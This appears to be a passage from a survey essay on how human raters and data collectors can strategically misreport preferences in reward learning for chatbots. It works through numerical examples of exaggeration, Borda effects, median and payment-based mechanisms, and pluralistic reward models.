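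If the raters are voters and never have to pay the amounts they state, they can exaggerate without limit. Suppose Ann would pay $1 for A and Bob would pay $2 for B. If both tell the truth, the best-fitting rewards put B ahead by 50 cents, the average of +$2 and −$1. Ann can put A ahead by claiming $3, and Bob can respond by claiming $4, which puts them in the same bidding war as Carol and Dan.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

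Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. This ends the bidding war, because a rater who multiplies all her amounts by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten. But she can still exaggerate some preferences relative to others. Suppose a rater judges four pairs, with positive amounts for the first answer in a pair and negative amounts for the second:

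| | Amounts | Standard deviation | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 2, -2, 2, -2 | 2 | 1, -1, 1, -1 |
| Strategic report | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 2.3, 0, 0, 0 |

By claiming not to care about the other three pairs, she more than doubles her influence over the first. She can gain much more when there are more pairs. If she judges 100 pairs and claims to care about only one, that pair's amount after division is about 10. A rater with 5,000 judgments, roughly the average in Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, could raise one pair's amount to about 71.

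This doesn't always benefit her, because she gives up her influence over the other three pairs. Suppose each pair is worth 2 points to her. If an extra unit of influence is equally useful on every pair, her honest report is worth 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the strategic one is worth 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. But if the other three results are already certain, the honest report is worth 2 and the strategic one is still worth 4.6.

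Dividing a rater's reports by their standard deviation works much like giving her a fixed budget of credits in quadratic voting, equal to everyone else's, since it roughly fixes the sum of the squares of her reports. If all pairs are equally contested, this gives her a reason to be honest about which pairs matter most to her. The greatest advantage goes to raters who know which pairs are closely contested, or who care about only one topic. Like a budget of credits, this method can't show that one rater has more at stake than another.

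### Response times

Some methods infer strength from how quickly people choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one answer or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in reward, the faster this happens. If $Y$ is 1 when a rater picks A and -1 when she picks B, and $T$ is her response time, then in suitable units

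$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{\text{average of } Y}{\text{average of } T}$$

A rater who almost always picks A and takes 0.48 units of time on average appears to have a gap of about 2. If she cuts that average to 0.25 units, her gap appears to be about 4.

The loss has to work with single choices instead of averages. It starts from a rough estimate $r_0$ of the reward gap and an estimate $t$ of the average response time, and then fits an improved gap $r$ by minimizing

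$$\big(Y - (T-t)\,r_0 - r\,t\big)^2$$

Suppose $r_0$ is 1 and $t$ is 0.8. A choice of A that takes the average time pulls the gap towards 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the same choice takes only 0.3 units, it pulls the gap towards 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. Ann can therefore exaggerate her preference by clicking quickly, and an annotator who clicks without reading has the same effect by accident.

Kaufmann and colleagues make this harder by ranking each rater's choices from fastest to slowest. If $s_j$ is the reward gap for the choice in place $j$, their loss is

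$$-\log \prod_{j} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{l \ge j} e^{s_l}}$$

The sum runs over that choice and all the slower ones, and the 1 stands for an imaginary choice with no gap, which always comes last. Each factor is larger when a faster choice has a larger gap than the slower ones. A rater who answers every question faster keeps the same ranking and gains nothing. To make one preference look stronger, she has to answer that question faster than her others, which she can do by waiting before she answers the ones that matter less to her.

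Response times are safest from exaggeration while raters don't know that anyone is using them, but their use may become more common. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone are not always enough to adapt a reward model to a new person, and shows that adding response times solves the problem.

### Plain comparisons

Raters can exaggerate even when they only choose between two answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, so a rater who always picks her favourite appears to feel more strongly than one who sometimes picks the other answer.

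Suppose Ann's true gap is 1 in favor of A, Bob's is 2 in favor of B, and they judge many similar pairs. If they choose as the formula predicts, Ann picks A 73% of the time and Bob picks A 12% of the time. Together they pick A in 42.5% of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward. If Ann always picks A, A's share rises to 56% and A gets the higher reward. If Bob then always picks B, A's share is half, and the difference in the strength of their preferences no longer affects the result.

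Raters usually see each pair only once, so a rater's consistency shows in her choices across similar pairs. An honest rater who mildly prefers answers that share her politics will sometimes choose the other answer because it is better written, while a strategic rater with the same preference will choose the answer that shares her politics every time.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features, and that the chatbot gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Training on pooled comparisons then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each question and gives the answer she picks.

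Under this lottery, a rater does best by always picking her favourite, for the same reason that raters are honest under random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the procedure becomes strategyproof when everyone does so. But each rater then reveals only which answer she prefers, so the rewards no longer reflect how strong her preference is.

A random dictatorship can lose much of the possible welfare when a minority cares much more than the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it may achieve almost none of it. They found much smaller losses with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and traffic dilemmas. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they felt.

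### Hidden Borda counts

Raters can also exaggerate in plain comparisons by ranking a rival last, as Laplace feared. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that fitting one reward model to the pooled choices of different people implicitly ranks answers by the Borda count. For example, if every rater compares every pair of answers once, an answer's Borda score is the number of comparisons it wins, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the highest reward to the answer with the most wins.

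For example, suppose five raters compare three answers, and three of them rank the answers X, Y, Z while the other two rank them Y, Z, X:

| | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Wins for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Two of X's supporters choose Z over Y | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, Y gets the highest reward. Two of X's supporters can change this by claiming that Z is better than Y. They have already chosen X over Y and can't express that preference more strongly, but they can reduce Y's wins against Z. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites this link to the Borda count as a reason annotators may want to misreport.

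### One strategic rater

Kleine Buening and colleagues also studied methods that estimate a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them. They describe each answer by a list of features and each rater by the weights she gives those features. Suppose answer A is moderately accurate and moderately friendly, with features (1/2, 1/2), while answer B is more accurate but not at all friendly, with features (3/4, 0). The first rater cares only about accuracy, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about friendliness, with weights (0, 1).

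A method that maximizes total welfare chooses A, because it is worth 1/2 to each rater and B is worth 3/4 to only one of them. But the first rater can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, by choosing answers as if her weights were (1, -1):

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| First rater, reporting (1, -1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Second rater | 1/2 | 0 |
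| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Total if the first rater misreports | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The method now chooses B, which raises her payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and leaves the second rater with nothing. She can exaggerate just by choosing B more often, without stating any numbers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, her honest gap of 1/4 would lead her to choose B over A about 56% of the time. She only has to choose it 68% of the time, as someone with a gap of 3/4 would.

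The same false report also works against a method that puts the worst-off rater first, because raters gain under such a method by exaggerating how badly they would do. Suppose the second rater instead has weights (1/2, 1/2). A is then worth 1/2 to both raters, while B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. If both are honest, the method chooses A, because the worse-off rater gets 1/2 instead of 3/8. If the first rater claims that A is worth 0 to her, she appears to be the worse-off rater under A, so the method switches to B and her payoff again rises to 3/4.

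Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the welfare that a welfare-summing method would otherwise achieve. For example, suppose A gives nine people almost 1 point each and a tenth person nothing, while B gives the tenth person 0.01 points and the others nothing. B also has plenty of some feature that nobody really cares about, and the method allows claims of up to 9 points. If the tenth person claims to love this feature as much as the method allows, B's reported total can slightly exceed A's. The method then chooses B, and the group gets 0.01 points instead of almost 9.

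In this example, one person's false claim must outweigh everyone else's honest preferences, so exaggeration works best when the others have mild preferences. The example also assumes that the other nine stay honest. If they exaggerated by the same factor, as the rules allow, they would easily win. But the example shows that restricting a rater to a plausible range is not enough protection if that range is wide.

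### Who has a reason to exaggerate

All these examples assume that raters care what the finished chatbot says, but many paid annotators probably don't. Whitfill and Slocum paid raters about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to predict each other's answers instead of exaggerating their own preferences. More than 6,400 annotators worked on NVIDIA's dataset, so each had little influence over the result.

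Annotators may not even have firm preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between texts and the researcher secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

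Indifferent annotators are unlikely to exaggerate, but they make it easier for others to do so. Suppose 90% of raters choose between A and B at random and the other 10% always choose A. A then wins 55% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, because the random choices cancel out. The developer may not notice. Wu found that the reward signal fell by half only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, and that even then the usual measure of accuracy hardly changed.

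Users have a clearer motive, since they use the chatbot themselves. An and Du suggest that users, annotators and people who test models for weaknesses may all try to steer a model, but don't measure how often this happens. A single user among millions gains little personally from exaggerating, but like a voter, she may do it because she thinks everyone would benefit.

Organized groups have the strongest motive to exaggerate and the best means of doing it. An activist group or a company can tell its supporters which answers to favour, as a party can with score ballots. A group that cares about one topic also benefits most from dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. If its members claim strong preferences on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, their amounts on that topic are about ten standard deviations.

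The organization that collects the feedback may also have a motive to skew the results, and it can do so without anyone exaggerating. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who decides which people judge which items. Suppose Alice tends to consider health answers unsafe and Bob tends to consider political answers unsafe. A collector who wants a stricter model can give the health answers to Alice and the political ones to Bob, with both doing the same amount of work and answering honestly.

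Liu and colleagues used real judgments of chatbot safety to simulate a data collector who decides who judges what based on people's past answers. The share of answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from about 16% to 72% in one version of the experiment, but only from 0% to 5% in another. The collector could also push a model's ratings of road hazards up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Assigning some raters by a rule that ignored their past judgments reduced the collector's influence over the road ratings.

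## Reward learning methods designed for strategic raters

A developer who expects raters to exaggerate can look for a strategyproof training method, which gives them no reason to. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, such a method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, or 1% with 100 raters.

### Turning reward learning into an election

The proof uses the training method to run an election in which voters rank candidates. Each candidate is represented by a chatbot answer with a feature that no other answer has, so raters can assign any values to the answers. Each voter becomes a rater who values her first choice at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and the others at almost 0. The candidate whose answer the method picks wins the election.

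If the method is strategyproof, so is the election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a method that doesn't use chance must then either follow a single rater's preferences or always choose between the same two answers. Suppose it follows the preferences of Ann, who likes A best and B almost as much, while everyone else likes B best and A least. It picks A, with a total of about 1, even though B's total is almost $k$. A method limited to two answers can do even worse, because everyone may find both of them nearly worthless.

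Among randomized methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only mixtures of these two kinds of rule. This leaves out some strategyproof rules, such as picking a rater at random and then flipping a coin between her first and second choices. But the limit still holds, because when the raters all want different answers, no strategyproof method can respond if one rater's stake grows far larger than the others'.

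A random dictatorship reaches the limit if no answer has negative utility for anyone. Each of the $k$ raters has a $1/k$ chance of getting her favourite answer, so the expected total utility is at least $1/k$ of the highest possible total. A designer can guarantee more only by assuming something about the raters' preferences or about what the chatbot can do.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. As in their examples of manipulation, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The developer takes four steps:

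1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, by finding the weights that make her own choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Surround each estimate with a *confidence set*, a region that very probably contains the weights behind her choices. More comparisons make it smaller.
3. Take the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Each rater's weights could lie anywhere in her confidence set, so repeat this for every combination, which gives a set of possible medians.
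4. Value each possible chatbot by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the one with the highest value.

Suppose three raters' estimated weights on humour are 0.2, 0.4 and -2, each with a margin of error of 0.1. The median lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the method makes the chatbot as funny as possible. With a margin of 0.3, the median could be anywhere from -0.1 to 0.5. Either more or less humour might then do harm, so the method chooses a neutral amount.

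When the developer averages each feature over all of a chatbot's answers, this method's guarantees require the achievable combinations to fill a box, meaning that any achievable level of humour can go with any achievable level of accuracy, length and so on. The best chatbot for a given set of weights then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. The size of a weight makes no difference, so with exact estimates and an odd number of raters, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and a rater who likes humour gains nothing by claiming to like it ten times as much.

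The box removes most trade-offs between features, since a chatbot never has to give up accuracy to be friendlier. Real chatbots often do face such trade-offs, and raters can then manipulate the median. Suppose the only choices are answers A and B from the earlier example, whose features for accuracy and friendliness are (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0):

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on friendliness |
|---|---|---|
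| First rater | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second rater | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third rater | 0.7 | 1 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Under the median weights, A is worth 0.55 and B about 0.53, so the method chooses A. The first rater would rather have B, since she values it at 0.75 and A at 0.7. If she claims not to care about friendliness, its median weight falls to 0.2, A's value falls to 0.45, and the method chooses B. If the options filled a box, they would also include a chatbot with accuracy 3/4 and friendliness 1/2, which all three raters would prefer to both A and B.

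### What the median guarantees

Even with a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. In the humour example with a margin of 0.3, the first rater can choose the funnier answer more consistently, so that her estimated weight is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The median then lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and she gets as much humour as possible instead of a neutral amount. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater can gain at most about

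$$\kappa \sqrt{d/n}$$

by misreporting. Here $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The number $\kappa$ is larger when her comparisons tell the developer little about some of the possible chatbots. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

Their second guarantee limits how far average welfare falls short of the best possible. The shortfall is at most about

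$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^{*} k \sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ is like $\kappa$ but concerns only the best chatbot. The guarantee also covers raters who exaggerate the size of their weights but not their direction. More raters shrink the first term but increase the second. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which means eight times as many comparisons in total.

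The first term relies on a lemma that the median of many raters' weights lies close to their average. This holds if the weights are spread symmetrically, but it fails when a minority has a strong preference. Suppose humour can range from -1 to 1, and 60% of raters give it a weight of 0.1 while the other 40% give it a weight of -1. The median weight is 0.1, so the method chooses maximum humour, which gives raters an average utility of -0.34. Minimum humour would have given them 0.34. Each minority rater's strong dislike counts for no more than a majority rater's mild liking, as when three bridge players with mild preferences outvote Mr. Smith. Adding more raters with the same mix of views doesn't narrow the gap.

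### Rewarding raters for accuracy

Developers can check some feedback against the facts. For instance, a navigation app might ask drivers whether a road is congested and later compare their answers with data from road sensors. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study platforms that fine-tune a language model on such reports and give more weight to raters who have been accurate. An earlier version, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), notes that developers usually average the feedback and ignore misreporting.

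Weighting raters by accuracy can itself reward exaggeration. In an example from Hao and Duan, the truth is 1 if a road is congested and 0 if it isn't. The platform gives a rater a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who is 60% sure of congestion and reports 0.6 gets a weight of 0.5 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, so her average weight is 0.3. If she reports 0.8 instead, she gets 1 if she is right and still 0 if she is wrong, which doubles her average to 0.6.

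Hedge, a standard method, has a similar flaw. After each report, it multiplies a rater's weight by $e^{-\eta(r-p)^2}$, where $r$ is the report, $p$ is the truth and $\eta$ controls how fast weights change. With $\eta$ at 1, a rater who is 80% sure maximizes their expected weight by reporting about 90%. Other methods estimate the truth from where raters agree, so raters can gain weight by siding with the majority.

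Hao and Duan multiply the weight by $1-\alpha(r-p)^2$ instead, where $\alpha$ is a small number. The expected weight now falls in direct proportion to the expected squared error. For a rater who believes the road is congested with probability $q$, that error is

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2 = q(1-q)+(r-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $r=q$. For the driver who is 60% sure, the expected error is 0.24 if she is honest and 0.28 if she reports 0.8. Imperfect sensors do little harm. If they are wrong 5% of the time, her best report is 0.59.

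Over time, the platform does almost as well as if it had known from the start which rater to trust. The difference between its total squared error and that of the best single rater is called *regret*. With $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, Hao and Duan prove that it is at most

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}.$$

For five raters, this is about 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. The median has no such guarantee, because it never gives more weight to a rater who is consistently accurate.

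In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also designed a version for platforms that can ask only one rater per round. In that version, the best rater's chance of being asked rose to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. In a test with real data, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether a radio channel was busy. Their method had the highest win rate, which is the share of questions that the fine-tuned model got right and the original got wrong. This measure ignores questions on which fine-tuning made the model worse. The reports came from radio measurements, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the incentive.

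Hao and Duan assume that raters want weight for its own sake, or for the pay that comes with it. A resident who instead wants to keep traffic off her street might report honestly for months to build up weight, then use it to claim falsely that her street is congested.

A more basic difficulty is that the method requires a true answer to compare reports with. Sensors can show whether a road was congested, but not whether a chatbot should joke about religion. The same problem affects methods for rewarding organizations that contribute data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards each contributor, such as a hospital, according to how well its data help predict a hidden test set. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium if nobody submits data under several names. In a dispute over values,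 the test set would consist of somebody's opinions, so the method would reward contributors for predicting those opinions.

Filters for careless raters don't need known correct answers, but they aren't designed to catch strategic raters. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and discard the feedback of users who seem to choose at random. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that a partisan chooses carefully on 90% of the questions and follows her politics on the other 10%, where each model is equally likely to give the answer she favors. She would choose the stronger model's answer 68% of the time, and the filter would rate her as 90% attentive.

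### Charging for influence

Payments can work even when the true answer is unknown, because they depend on how much one rater's report harms the others. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains the shared model to maximize the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

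Sun and colleagues scale each group's rewards so that, for example, the highest is 1. Without payments, a group that likes some answers more than others, but sees at least a little value in all of them, can always gain by claiming to like its worst answer less. Suppose two groups of one person each must share a model that can give answer A or B, which are equally likely before training. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the second values A at 0.2 and B at 1. With a common form of the penalty, the trained model gives A with probability

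$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total reported rewards. The payment extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to include any change in the penalty:

| | First group is honest | First group claims B is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answer A | 43% | 55% |
| True value to the first group | 0.713 | 0.775 |
| Payment | 0.030 | 0.123 |
| Value after payment | 0.683 | 0.652 |

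The group gains 0.06 by lying if there are no payments, but loses 0.03 if there are. The payments also remove a group's incentive to overstate its size. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common forms of the penalty, any other payment rule that ensures honesty can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

To calculate the payments, the provider must know what model it would have trained without each group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this work. The provider can use versions of the model saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but doesn't strictly guarantee honesty. It can also stop the extra runs early, in which case honesty is still each group's best strategy, but the provider may have to pay a group.

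The experiments used Llama 2 with two simulated groups, one valuing harmlessness and the other humour, and then with groups that had different priorities for summaries. To save computation, the final model was chosen from a limited set of blended models instead of fully training a new one for each report. Without payments, a group could gain by overstating its size or by making its preferences look more opposed to the other group's, but honest reporting was best in every case tested once payments were added.

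*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies similar payments to individual raters, who divide 100% between the possible answers. In one example, a rater favours A by 60% to 40%, while all the others favour B by 80% to 20%. One possible rule takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, A gets about 33%. The first rater can raise A's share to 60%, exactly what she wants, by claiming to favour A by about 87% to 13%. Park and colleagues would charge her for moving the result away from what the others want.

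Both designs assume that everyone's preferences convert into money at the same rate. In Park and colleagues' design, a result that is a given distance from a rater's opinion costs her a fixed amount, however much she cares about the question. In the example with two groups, suppose a point of reward is worth ten times as much money to the first group as the provider assumes. The group's lie then gains it 0.62 and adds only 0.09 to its payment. Groups could state their values in dollars instead, but richer groups would then have more influence.

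Charging raters is also hard to arrange, since developers normally pay them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax raters or that companies could adjust raters' pay, while Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments are easier to use where participants already expect to pay for influence. Hao and Duan report that Soumalias, Curry and Seuken have designed auction-style payments for language models in online advertising, and that Dubey and colleagues have designed auctions that involve summaries written by a language model.

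A developer could also have a neural network learn the rule. An and Du review such methods, mostly for auctions. A program searches for each participant's most profitable lie, and training penalizes the rule by the amount the participant would gain from it. If the search misses the most profitable lies, the finished rule still rewards lying, though it appears not to. So far, researchers can prove only in restricted settings that a trained rule leaves no profitable lie.

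### Separate models for people who disagree

Raters compete because they share one model. Park and colleagues also propose personal reward models, which use the same features for everyone but give each person her own weights. If Ann's chatbot follows only Ann's weights, exaggerating gives her a chatbot that suits her less well. But the company has to make some decisions for everybody, such as which requests the chatbot refuses, and raters can still exaggerate about those.

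Most people also provide too little feedback for an accurate personal model. Park and colleagues therefore offer a version that sorts raters into clusters and trains one model for each. More clusters fit people's tastes better but leave less data for each model. Raters may then exaggerate to influence the clusters. Suppose three departments of equal size want chatbots with different levels of formality, from 0 to 1, but the company can afford only two. It gives the two departments with the closest reports a shared chatbot, set to the average of what they ask for:

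| | Formality it wants | What it gets if all are honest | What it gets if the third reports 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First department | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second department | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Third department | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

By exaggerating, the third department gets a chatbot of its own and ends up 0.11 from its ideal instead of 0.15. The other two departments each end up 0.2 from theirs.

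*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models without sorting raters into groups, and weights the models so that they disagree in the same proportions as the raters. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then models with 70% of the total weight should too. A set of models that achieves this for every pair of answers is *pairwise calibrated*. The method counts only which answer each rater prefers, so raters can't gain influence by claiming a stronger preference.

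A small set of models can come close to this goal. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of raters. In their experiments, such sets matched the raters' disagreements better than the best possible single reward model.

But matching the raters' split on every pair doesn't determine which answers people will see. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, so that every pair splits 50-50. Two reward models with these rankings would be perfectly calibrated and would choose X and Z half the time each. Two models with the rankings Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y would also be perfectly calibrated, but they would choose Y and Z half the time each and never X. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different sets of models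 fit the same data.

The developer must also decide how to use the models, and Halpern and colleagues describe three options. One is to let each user pick a model, which largely ends the competition over answers that affect only that user. Another is to choose a model at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight. This resembles a random dictatorship and, like one, can miss popular compromises. The third is to show users an answer from every model or combine the answers into a single statement, but combining them means weighing the views against each other again.

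Raters can also compete over the weights. If an activist group recruits enough supporters to grow from 10% of the raters to 30%, models that reflect its views should get about 30% of the weight, even if every supporter is honest. A developer who collects only the totals for each pair can't detect this. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove models that disagree with the raters unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This would help against a fringe group's recruitment only if the group were still a small minority. It could also remove the views of a genuine minority, depending on the threshold.
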